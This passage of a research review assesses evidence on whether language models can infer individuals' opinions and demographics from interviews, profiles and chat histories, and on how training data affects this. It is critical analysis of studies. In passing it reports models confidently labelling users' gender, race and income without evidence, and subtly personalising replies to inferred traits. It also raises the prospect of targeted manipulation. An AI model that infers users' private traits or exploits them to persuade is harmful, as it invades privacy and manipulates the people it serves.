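The records may not have contained the relevant information, or the model may have failed to use it. Ahn and colleagues partly separated these possibilities with a *ridge regression*, a statistical method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of many others and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. For each question, they trained the regression on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the answers of the others. The regression had a de-meaned R² of 9.00% in the Columbia study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with the language models' 4.44% and 5.28%.

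So the records contained at least two to three times as much usable information as the language models extracted. The regression had an advantage, because it had learned from many other people how a given kind of record goes with a given answer. But that is aggregate knowledge, of a narrow and very specific kind, so the language models' shortfall was not only a shortage of facts about the individuals. (Fine-tuning the language model itself on human answers is a different intervention, with different results.)

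Even the regression left most of the stable signal unexplained. Either the records contain little information about many of the questions, or a weighted sum is too simple to capture what the records contain.

Opinions about policy were an exception. On ten questions about participants' own support for policies, the language model recovered question-specific signal worth 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations, roughly a quarter of the signal available. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 points, about 1% of the signal available. Participants' question-specific answers were almost equally consistent in both sets, so the difference comes from what the model could predict. When participants estimated how much of the public supported the same ten policies, the model recovered only 1.5 points.

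A likely explanation is that policy opinions in the United States follow party and ideology, and the records include both. This fits Ahn and colleagues' results from an older dataset in the same analysis, where GPT-3's predictions for an American election survey explained 21% of the variation between people in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism. However, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, so political subjects are not generally easy to predict. Still, the exception concerns politics, where worries about microtargeting began. It is also consistent with the advertising experiments of Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, in which targeting by one characteristic worked as well as targeting by several.

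### Evidence from two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that individual information can make a large difference. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script from an existing research project and asked about their life stories, work, health, money, politics and religion. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later.

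The first version of the study became well known for its result on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour. Agents with access to a person's interview matched that person's answers 85% as accurately as the person did when retaking the survey two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the figure for agents with only demographics at about 70%, and calls the 15-point difference the best existing estimate of what an interview adds.

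Peng and colleagues objected that Park and colleagues had not released the interviews, so outsiders could not judge how close the interviews came to revealing the survey answers. They also objected that Park and colleagues had calculated correlations across questions within each person, instead of across people within each question.

The second objection is that a model can achieve a high correlation across questions by knowing the average answer to each question, which it can learn without any information about the person. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 85, 55 and 15, Ben answers them with 75, 45 and 25, and a model predicts 80, 50 and 20 for both. Its predictions correlate above 0.99 with each person's answers because both like the first proposal and dislike the third, as most people do. But the predictions don't distinguish Ann from Ben on any question.

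In Park and colleagues' personality data, a high correlation between predicted and actual scores is little evidence that the model could tell people apart. When the model had only demographics, its predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.73 across five personality traits. But its average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as from giving everybody the sample average.

The study remains informative despite this objection. With the interview and survey answers together, the error on the personality traits fell to 0.47, well below the error from predicting the sample average for everyone. The error for the participants' own retest was 0.30. A late-2026 revision of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 alongside the original GPT-4o, also reports the comparison that earlier studies lacked. Giving everyone the most common answer to each of 150 survey questions is right 59.3% of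 the time. No method that gives everyone the same answer to a question can do better on this measure, so a higher score requires some ability to tell people apart.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
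| The interview and the survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. With demographics alone, Opus 5.5 was barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. With the interview and survey together, it closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. It also agreed with the real person more often (73% of questions) than with a version of itself that had no personal information (64%), reversing a result of Peng and colleagues.

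Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, did about four points better than GPT-4o in every row, including the rows with little individual information. But both models gained about as much from individual information. Going from demographics to the fullest record added 12.1 points for GPT-4o and 12.4 for Opus 5.5. The comparison is slightly rough because GPT-4o received more elaborate instructions.

After collecting the data but before revising the paper, three of the researchers, including Park, founded a company that sells AI simulations of people. The researchers had planned the comparison between interviews and demographics in advance, but not the survey and combined conditions. These are reasons to be somewhat cautious about the exact figures, but not to dismiss a gain this large.

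### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues found a large benefit and Peng and colleagues a small one. Newer models can't be the main reason, since GPT-4o is older than GPT-4.1 and also showed the large benefit. Scoring explains part of the difference. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, whereas Peng and colleagues gave near misses most of the credit, which favours average answers. But the Columbia twins also did poorly on correlation across people, which doesn't reward average answers.

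A better explanation is how closely the record bears on the questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated the interview. Of the remaining questions, participants had stated their answers to about 10% in the interview, and had stated or implied them for 41%. For example, someone who mentions being on disability for 17 years implies that they have no supervisor at work. Participants stated or implied their answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but to only about a quarter of those about political and moral attitudes. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new subjects, for which a record of personality tests and economic preferences often contained little relevant information.

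That is only part of the explanation, because the interview still gave a five-point advantage over demographics on questions whose answers it neither stated nor clearly implied. But it fits the contrast between policy opinions and other questions in Ahn and colleagues' analysis. Information about a person helps a great deal when it concerns the question being asked, and much less when a model has to infer the person's view of something unrelated from their general character.

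The length of a record seems to matter less than its content. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, keeping about three quarters of the advantage over demographics. With bullet-point summaries of the interviews, accuracy was 68.7%. Peng and colleagues similarly found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. But when Park and colleagues' participants wrote a paragraph describing themselves as they might to a stranger, it was no more useful than demographics for predicting their survey answers. People write similar paragraphs in a chatbot's custom instructions, and these may help a model predict their opinions much less than they fear.

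The gains also did not extend to economic games, in which people decided how much money to keep, share or entrust to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the sample average gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices on a retest differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. The interviews gave a basis for inferring a person's choice in only about 5% of cases. It would take separate experiments to show whether better prediction makes a model more persuasive.

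## Measuring what a model infers when no profile is supplied

Most people ask a chatbot to do things like fix a spreadsheet or word a difficult email, without ever giving it a two-hour interview about their lives. The inference version of the claim is that a model can learn enough about a reader from such messages to exploit that reader. Researchers have mostly tested this with traits like age, gender and country, because a short survey can establish the right answers.

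*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested what language models could infer about Reddit users from their comments. Much of the earlier privacy research had looked for personal data that models memorise in training and repeat. The models' inferences were highly accurate and came close to human performance.

Such tests can easily mislead, because the text may state what the model is supposed to infer. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a comment by somebody who cuts their own hair to avoid Zürich barbers' prices, which is a good clue to where the commenter lives. But the comment also mentions having a high income, so a model can get income right without inferring it.

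A sound test starts with people who have answered a survey about themselves. The researchers remove every message in which someone states the trait being inferred. They show the model a small part of the remaining text, then gradually more, to see how much the extra text helps. They compare the model's answers with the *majority guess*, which assigns everyone to the most common group.

Whether the model is allowed to decline to answer also matters. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a model guesses 24 facts about a user after every five sessions and can answer "undetermined" when it has no basis for a guess. If a model has to guess every time, its score also includes guesses it had no evidence for.

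### Complete chat histories

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran this kind of test on real conversations. In February 2026, paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories, about 1.24 million messages in all, and answered a demographic survey. The researchers excluded people with ten messages or fewer, which left 1,057 users.

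About a third of the messages contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or moods. Direct statements of age or gender were rare. Among the messages with personal information, only 1.5% concerned age and 0.3% gender.

To remove open disclosures, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, label each message safe or unsafe. The instructions covered disclosures of age, gender, family role, religion and background, with examples such as "I am 25" and "As an Indian". The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the safe messages alone, after writing two or three sentences of reasoning. It made 20 guesses for each trait, starting with the first 5% of the user's messages and adding another 5% each time.

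The table shows the share of users the model classified correctly. The first row follows from the make-up of the sample.

| Share of history | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority guess) | 43.1% | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| 5% | 58.6% | 72.8% | 43.4% |
| 25% | 75.1% | 74.9% | 48.7% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 51.9% |
| 100% | 81.1% | 76.1% | 52.0% |

With the first 5% of a user's history, the model beat the majority guess by 7 points on gender and 15 on country. With the full history, its lead grew to only 10 points on gender but to 38 on country. Histories averaged around a thousand messages, so 5% of the average user's history was dozens of messages, more than a typical chat contains.

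The paper's headline scores make the model's lead look larger because they use weighted F1 instead of accuracy. For one group, say women, *precision* is the share of the model's "female" guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of women it labels female. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size. Guessing "male" for everyone gets an F1 of 0.79 for men and 0 for women, which averages to 0.52, although the guess is right for 66% of users. Llama scored 0.76, a gap of 24 points in weighted F1 that corresponds to a gap of 10 points in accuracy. On age, Llama's 0.51 was barely better than the 0.48 of a conventional classifier that the researchers trained on users' vocabulary, style and topics.

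The result for country also needs some caution, because the model had strong evidence of where people lived even without open declarations. The filter's instructions didn't mention cities or currencies, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers also removed place names. Many Brazilians could also be identified by their Portuguese.

More history did not improve accuracy for every group. Accuracy for Indian users rose from 85% with a quarter of the history to 95% with all of it, while accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94% to 81%. The model correctly classified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over from their full histories.

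Llama's errors show what it assumed from training. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. When it placed a user outside the four countries, it named the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases. In its written reasoning, it took technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill and fluent English as signs of a Westerner, and modern interests as a sign of youth. A model's stated reasoning isn't always the cause of its answer, but here it fits the errors. When a user asked about Linux, the assumption that the user was a man came from training.

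On samples of 100 cases, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right about gender 62% of the time and age 38% of the time, compared with 76% and 51% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Giving the larger model twenty times as much history raised its accuracy by only 3 points on gender and 9 on age. Though the samples were small, the choice of model mattered more than the amount of text for gender and age, while the extra text mattered more for country.

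A political persuader would care more about how people vote. For 212 of the Indian users, the model also guessed whether they had supported the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 general election. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.52 from ChatGPT histories and 0.46 from the same people's Google searches. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, so it is unclear how much the messages helped.

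### Single conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a newer open model from China, and concluded that language models struggle to infer people's sociodemographic traits. The model had to guess seven traits from one conversation at a time. The conversations came from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 English conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries who had also described themselves in a survey. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two traits, gender and whether the person was a native speaker of English.

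Their scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals plain accuracy when each person gets exactly one label. That makes it possible to put the two studies side by side:

| | Model | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, full histories (Llama 3.3 70B) | 76.1% | 65.9% |
| Gender, single conversations (Kimi K2.6) | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Age, full histories (Llama 3.3 70B) | 52.0% | 40.1% |
| Age, single conversations (Kimi K2.6) | 50.5% | 52.8% |

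Both models beat the majority guess on gender by about 9 or 10 points, so the studies' gender results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Their age results disagree. The comparison is rough because Kimi chose among three age brackets and three genders, while Llama chose among four age brackets and two genders.

The amount of text probably explains much of the disagreement. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the first 5% of a history improved on the majority guess for age by only 3 points, so a single conversation should reveal very little. The PRISM participants were also paid to chat for research. In about 60% of the conversations, they were instructed to discuss their values or something controversial, which gave them less reason to mention their own jobs and problems.

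The tasks also differed. Kimi had to answer for all seven traits at once, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. Llama guessed one trait at a time and wrote out its reasons first, which improved its accuracy.

Like the average answer in the digital-twin data, the majority guess had an advantage over the model because it relies on knowing which group is the largest in the sample. On education, Kimi was right 33% of the time, the rate expected from picking at random among three levels, while the majority guess was right 60% of the time. The majority guess's advantage is only a partial defence of Kimi, though, because Kimi guessed "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often. Many of its correct answers may have come from those defaults rather than from anything in the conversation.

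Results on artificial conversations tend to look better. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time across 240 synthetic conversations. That figure covers only the traits the model chose to guess, about 43% of those possible, whereas Kimi had to guess every trait. Text written to portray a particular kind of person may also contain clearer clues than people leave by accident. Neplenbroek and colleagues likewise conclude that inference is considerably harder in realistic conversations.

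Still, even very simple programs can infer some information about a writer from ordinary text. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained small statistical classifiers to predict traits from more than a million Reddit comments. They scored the results by macro F1, which weights each group equally regardless of size. On average, the classifiers beat always guessing the largest group by 0.25 for gender and by 0.20 to 0.23 for personality traits.

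These gains are smaller than they sound. When two groups are equally common, always guessing one of them gives a macro F1 of 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 over that baseline reaches only about 0.58, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. The researchers also focused on forums and traits that had looked promising in earlier runs, and they left in explicit statements such as "I'm a single male".

### Guesses made without evidence

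A model may confidently describe a user's traits without any information about them. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as how to improve a credit score, and asked them to guess the asker's gender, race, economic status, location and education. Each trait had two possible values. The researchers had removed any question containing names, pronouns or cultural references, so they counted only a refusal to guess as correct.

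GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, and GPT-5 almost never did. When models guessed, they usually described the author as male, White, well-off, urban and educated. Given a question about what to know before going on a cruise, one model answered that the author was probably a woman, because women plan ahead for holidays, and probably White and well-off, because such people take more cruises.

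Every model received the same questions, so the differences between models came from training. Size did not explain them, since some mid-sized models guessed more often than larger ones. Panda and colleagues attribute the differences to post-training and related choices. The context can also suppress guessing. When the researchers added an instruction encouraging models to abstain, most of the guesses disappeared.

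The questions may contain slightly more information about who asked them than the researchers suggest. Topics vary between groups, so a question about cruises may be slight evidence about the asker's income. That evidence would justify only a small change in a probability, not a definite label. The researchers could not check whether any guess was right, because no real user wrote these questions for the test.

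Someone judging a claim of manipulation may mistake a model's default guess for an inference about a particular user. A model that calls every user an educated city-dweller will often be right, and a user may be impressed. But anyone who asked the same question would get the same guess, so it reflects aggregate knowledge, even though it is presented as information about the individual.

### Decoding a trait, stating it and using it

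Studies of what a model infers about its user measure different things. Some decode a user trait from the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Others ask the model to state the trait. A few test whether the trait changes the model's replies to unrelated requests, which is what matters to a reader.

Decoding became well known through a dashboard that Chen and colleagues built in 2024. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. Dashboard users could see and change the estimates.

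The demonstration used synthetic conversations. On real ones, Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Their best macro F1 was around 0.4 with all the groups included and around 0.7 with only two equally common groups.

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the trait. The probe learns from labelled examples which activations go with which people. Activations carry information about the user's words, and word choice varies with age and education, so a probe can find a pattern that has no effect on the model's replies.

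Asking the model has the opposite weakness, because the model may not state something present in its activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder that recovered a model's assumptions about its user better than direct questions did. The decoder also predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited its internals. That prediction is better evidence than a probe alone, because it connects the decoded trait to behaviour. So although GPT-5 refused to guess in DAIQ, something in its activations may still have corresponded to a guess.

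*Circuit tracing* starts from an answer and works backwards to the parts of the network that contributed to it. In one case study in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B messages in which a user mentions a habit, such as lifting heavy weights, and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia information box about themselves. The researchers filled in the start of the box, up to the entry for gender, so that the model's next word had to be a guess at the user's gender, and then traced which neurons had contributed to that guess.

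Several of the neurons had descriptions related to gender, and one contributed more to the answer in every "male" example than in any of the others. The researchers call the set-up relatively contrived. The experiment shows how the model guesses a user's gender when it has to, but not whether it does so when the same user asks for a training plan. The researchers also found that the model doesn't store its inferences about the user at any fixed position in the text, which makes them hard to extract.

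Panda and colleagues tested whether a model's guess about a user's gender affects its replies. They compared its ordinary answer to a question with its answers when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 to the answer for a man and 0.96 to the answer for a woman. Panda and colleagues interpret this as silent personalisation, but the question's topic could explain both the guess and the similarity, even if the model makes no guess while replying. A question about software might lead the model to guess "male" when asked for the user's gender, and separately to write a technical answer that resembles the one it writes for men.

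To separate the effect of topic from that of demographic group, Neplenbroek and colleagues ended each conversation with an unrelated request for advice, such as what salary to ask for in a new job, and compared the answers of three open models. Where salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. But recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

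The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted the salary Llama recommended. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job hunting. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why the model recommended slightly lower salaries to them on average, and it could have done so without inferring their age.

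The researchers then compared pairs of users. When two people belonged to the same group and discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary recommendations for them differed by $1,483 on average. The average difference was $25 larger ($1,508) for pairs from different groups who discussed the same topic, and $194 larger ($1,677) for pairs from the same group who discussed different topics.

These differences came from the context, and the model presumably learned to associate luxury with high pay in training. To show that a model has inferred users' ages, a researcher has to compare its advice to young and old users who discussed the same things, because a difference in advice could otherwise reflect what they discussed.

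The models could answer only with a salary or a yes or no, so the test would have missed a change in tone or emphasis, or a model agreeing more with users whose views it could infer. The models were also not instructed to persuade, and if they had been, they might have made more use of whatever they had inferred about the reader.

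## Changing what a model learns about people in training

The experiments so far varied what a model was told about a person and kept its weights fixed. To test what training contributes, researchers give every version of a model the same information about each person and change only the training data. They can add human data by training on people's recorded answers and choices, or remove it by filtering text about people out of the pretraining data.

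If a model predicts people better after such training, it may have learned more about people in general, or it may have become better at using facts about one person. A mismatched profile can separate the two. Let S be the model's score, where higher is better. The change in the value of individual information is

[S(after, right profile) − S(after, mismatched profile)] − [S(before, right profile) − S(before, mismatched profile)]

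If training added only aggregate knowledge, the score should rise about equally with either profile, so the difference between the two gains should be near zero. Most studies report only the score with the right profile before and after training, which mixes gains from aggregate knowledge with gains from better use of the profile.

### Fine-tuning on people's answers

*Fine-tuning* means taking a finished model and continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of data. To fine-tune on human behaviour, researchers assemble examples that contain a record of a person, a question, and the answer that person really gave. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

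loss = −log p(answer | record, question)

summed over the examples. The loss is small when the model gives the real answer a high probability. A model can reduce it without learning anything about individuals, simply by learning which answers are common.

Suppose three people answer 60, 70 and 80, and a model predicts 80, 60 and 70 for them. The predictions have the same average and spread as the answers, so they describe the group perfectly, but they are worse than useless for predicting individuals because their correlation with the answers is −0.5. Researchers therefore score a model's ability to describe a group separately from its ability to predict individuals.

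*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models matched the distribution of human behaviour and predicted individuals on economic games, a personality questionnaire and other tasks. Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on choices from psychology experiments, ranked second at matching the distribution and 18th at predicting individuals. Its predictions varied 93% as much as people's responses, compared with 53 to 70% for the leading general-purpose models, but it often assigned those responses to the wrong people.

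The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, with 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 649,394 examples that did not overlap with the test. Performance improved by 46 to 63% on distributions and by 4.0 to 12.3% on individuals. Even the smaller gain on individuals may overstate how well the models learned to use individual information, because the individual scores do not correct for the average answer to each question.

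The same benchmark shows how much information about an individual helped those two models before any fine-tuning. Given only a person's demographics, they predicted answers to the personality questionnaire correctly 24.3% and 28.4% of the time. Given the person's answers to all the other questions, they were right 37.2% and 43.9% of the time, a relative improvement of more than half. The comparison with the fine-tuning gains is rough, since those are averages over many tasks. But for predicting one person's answers, having that person's answers to closely related questions in the context seems to have helped much more than training on hundreds of thousands of examples of other people's behaviour.

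The distribution gains still matter for the general-knowledge version of the claim, because a model that knows more accurately how opinions are distributed in a population could choose a better message to send to everyone.

### When fine-tuning makes individual prediction worse

Ahn and colleagues examined two of the digital twins after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and tested it on their new studies. Toubia and colleagues had lightly trained GPT-4.1-mini on data from 500 participants. Both models recovered less of the question-specific part of people's opinions than they did without fine-tuning. The share of the variance in deviations that they recovered fell from 4.31% to 1.71% for GPT-4.1 and from 5.67% to 0.52% for GPT-4.1-mini.

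In the first case, fine-tuning raised the typical spread of predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, the kind of change it is usually praised for. But the model had become worse at predicting who held which opinion, so the wider spread mostly added error.

Fine-tuning on human answers also made both models worse at predicting average answers. The correlation between predicted and actual item means fell from 0.77 to 0.59 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.70 to 0.29 for the smaller model. The training seems to have damaged their knowledge of these questions generally, and a better procedure might avoid that, so neither result shows that fine-tuning on human answers must hurt. The results do show that a realistic spread of answers is not evidence that a model has learned to distinguish people.

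A larger training set gave a more encouraging result, but only on familiar ground. Socrates is a 14-billion-parameter model that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned on 170 social-science experiments, keeping another 40 for testing. Ahn and colleagues calculated its de-meaned R², the measure of how well a model tells people apart:

| Model | The 170 training experiments | The 40 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
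| Socrates, trained to reproduce answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, trained to prefer real answers to wrong ones | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Both versions of Socrates did far better than the untuned model on the training experiments. On the new ones, one did worse than the untuned model and the other matched it. GPT-4o-mini is a different model, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the drop in each version's performance from the training experiments to the new ones is hard to explain unless most of what it learned about individuals was specific to the training experiments. Someone who tests such a model only on studies from its training set will greatly overestimate how well it can infer a stranger's view of a new subject.

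### Predicting a person's next choice

Surveys give a model one answer at a time, whereas many psychology experiments record a long sequence of decisions by the same person. Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 smaller models on the same data.

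Each model's score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. On new participants in the same experiments, fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.188 on average across the eight models that allow the fairest comparison. This corresponds to giving the real choice about 21% more probability (e^0.188 ≈ 1.21). Making a fine-tuned model 23 times larger, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, lowered the score by only 0.019, which corresponds to about 2% more probability.

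All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on experiments represented in the training data, but only three did so on experiments that were not.

Oh and Gobet also removed parts of the context to find out which ones the models were using. Without the task instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When the researchers also replaced what the participant had seen and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models predicted slightly worse than chance, even though the context still included the participant's earlier choices. The models had learned in training how people react to particular outcomes, and to apply this they needed the context to include the outcomes this participant had experienced.

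Oh and Gobet also ran controls with non-cognitive and behavioural data, and reported that the gain came specifically from cognitive data, not from fine-tuning itself. But Psych-101 doesn't track the same person across experiments, so researchers can't use it to test whether a model has learned anything about a person that carries over to a different situation.

For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had about 600 Americans each complete tasks from two of four families: gambling on options with unknown rewards ("bandits"), weighing risk or delay, learning patterns, and sharing money or cooperating. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. They then tested it on new people, giving it each person's own record, somebody else's, or none. Lower scores are better.

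| Task to predict | No record | Another person's record | The right person's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
| Risk and delay | 0.889 | 0.858 | 0.790 |
| Learning patterns | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| Social choices | 1.125 | 1.119 | 1.065 |

The right record was best in every row, so the model used facts about the individual. A stranger's record also helped a little, perhaps because it showed how people tend to behave in such tasks. For learning patterns, the stranger's record provided three quarters of the total benefit, and a researcher who compared only the first and last columns would have credited all of that benefit to individual information. The differences are small partly because the model was always given the person's earlier choices in the task it was predicting, even when it had no record from another task.

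Asano and colleagues ran the same test on their own 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, the model before the extra training. Replacing a stranger's record with the right person's improved this earlier model's score by 0.012 to 0.176, depending on the task family, and the later model's by 0.006 to 0.068. The extra training made predictions better overall, but the right record helped less after training in all four families.

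That conclusion needs some caution because the earlier model scored much worse on this test, and this way of scoring exaggerates differences between poor predictions. Other evidence also points the other way. When the researchers trained classifiers to read a person's tendencies, such as a taste for risk, from the model's activations, accuracy improved after the extra training in seven of the eight comparisons across tasks. The extra training may have improved how the model represents people without changing its predictions much.

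### Chiron

Chiron, released in November 2026, is the strongest evidence that training on human data can improve predictions about individuals. Ye, Huo and colleagues built it from an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and describe it in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026). They trained and tested it on 288,307 records of people, including questionnaires, essays and social-media posts.

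The researchers trained the model on three tasks together: estimating 109 psychological traits from a person's record, predicting answers withheld from that record, and imitating the range of responses in published experiments. Individual responses to those experiments are rarely public, so for the third task they edited model-written answers until the averages, spreads and effects matched the published ones.

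Every model received the same records and questions in the test of individual prediction. The score is the share of withheld questions that a model answered exactly right, averaged over areas of behaviour such as personality, attitudes and mental health.

| | Chiron | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 areas | 50.4% | 41.8% |
| The 25 areas in its prediction training | 52.2% | 42.5% |
| The 4 areas left out | 39.1% | 37.0% |

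The reported improvement of up to 28.4% is relative to the weakest of three leading models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). The improvement over the strongest is about 21%. The fairest comparison for the effect of training is with the original Qwen model, which scored 38.2%. Training on human data raised its score by about 12 percentage points, while the information about each person stayed the same.

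In the four areas left out of the prediction training, Chiron's lead shrank from nearly 10 points to 2. Even these areas were not wholly new to it, because three of the four are questionnaires that also appear in the data for the trait-estimation task, which trained the same weights. The pattern resembles that of Socrates, except that Chiron kept a lead.

The records were also unusually informative. In one kind of example, the model gets someone's World Values Survey answers about family and work and predicts their answer on whether cheating on taxes is justifiable. In another, it gets someone's answers to part of a personality questionnaire and predicts the rest. The models compared with Chiron had the same records, so this doesn't explain its lead. But a chat assistant seldom has half of a user's completed questionnaire, so the scores are weak evidence of what it could predict from a request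 to fix a spreadsheet.

The larger difficulty is Ye and colleagues' choice of comparisons. Chiron had trained on more than a million recorded answers, so it could learn how common each answer was. As with the digital twins, this can raise a score without any ability to tell people apart. The main results include neither a predictor that gives everyone the most common answer nor a test with mismatched records, so they cannot show how much of the 12 points came from better aggregate knowledge.

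Such a simple predictor can be hard to beat. In *Probable but Not Valid*, another study from the autumn of 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The models received 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and forecast their answers to 68 questions about work. Every model's forecasts were less accurate than the answer frequencies of the other employees. A regression trained on 163 other people, using the same 11 facts, improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. Chiron's records were much richer, so it could well beat the frequencies.

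Some of Chiron's other results do require telling people apart. Its estimates of people's traits from their writing correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. Guessing the same score for everyone would earn no credit on this measure. Chiron's estimates account for about 15% of the variation between people, a modest gain over the other models' 10 to 12%.

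Ye and colleagues also changed a fictional person's habits step by step, from disorganised to organised, and asked the models to predict how much the person would like a job keeping employee records, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chiron's prediction rose steadily, from 2.3 to 2.9, 3.6 and 4.4. The original Qwen model stayed near 1 for the first three steps and then jumped to 5. Both models used the facts, but training on human data had taught Chiron to give some weight to partial evidence. This is a single constructed example, but it suggests one way aggregate knowledge could make a profile more useful.

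None of these studies measured persuasion. Ye and colleagues warn that inferring people's dispositions could enable targeted persuasion or manipulation, but no one has tested whether Chiron would write more persuasive messages than the model it came from.

### Removing knowledge of people

The opposite experiment would train a model on text with human psychology and opinion filtered out, then measure how well it persuades. No published study appears to have done this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out discussion of AI, not of people, and measured the model's own tendencies. Kumar and Garrabrant's case for systems without human models therefore lacks a direct test.

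Filtering does work for some other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from pretraining as a stand-in for potentially dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, because it reduced medical ability just as much while harming other abilities less. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. With filtering, the largest would take about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level of medical ability.

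Later training can restore what a filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made this harder by alternating ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way could still be fine-tuned to match an unfiltered model on medical papers, but this took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

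Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in its context. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of pretraining. Their models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when it was supplied in the context, for instance by a search tool. By analogy, a model trained without psychology might still manipulate a reader if someone put the missing knowledge in its context.

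In the biological case, the context can contain the knowledge that the filter removed. A profile that only records facts about the reader would not supply the missing knowledge in this way. A model with a stored memory of a user's night shifts still needs aggregate knowledge about people to interpret it. Filtering could therefore make profiles less useful as well as weaken general persuasion. A handbook of sales techniques in an operator's hidden instructions would be closer to the search tool, as would a profile that already states which appeals work on this person.

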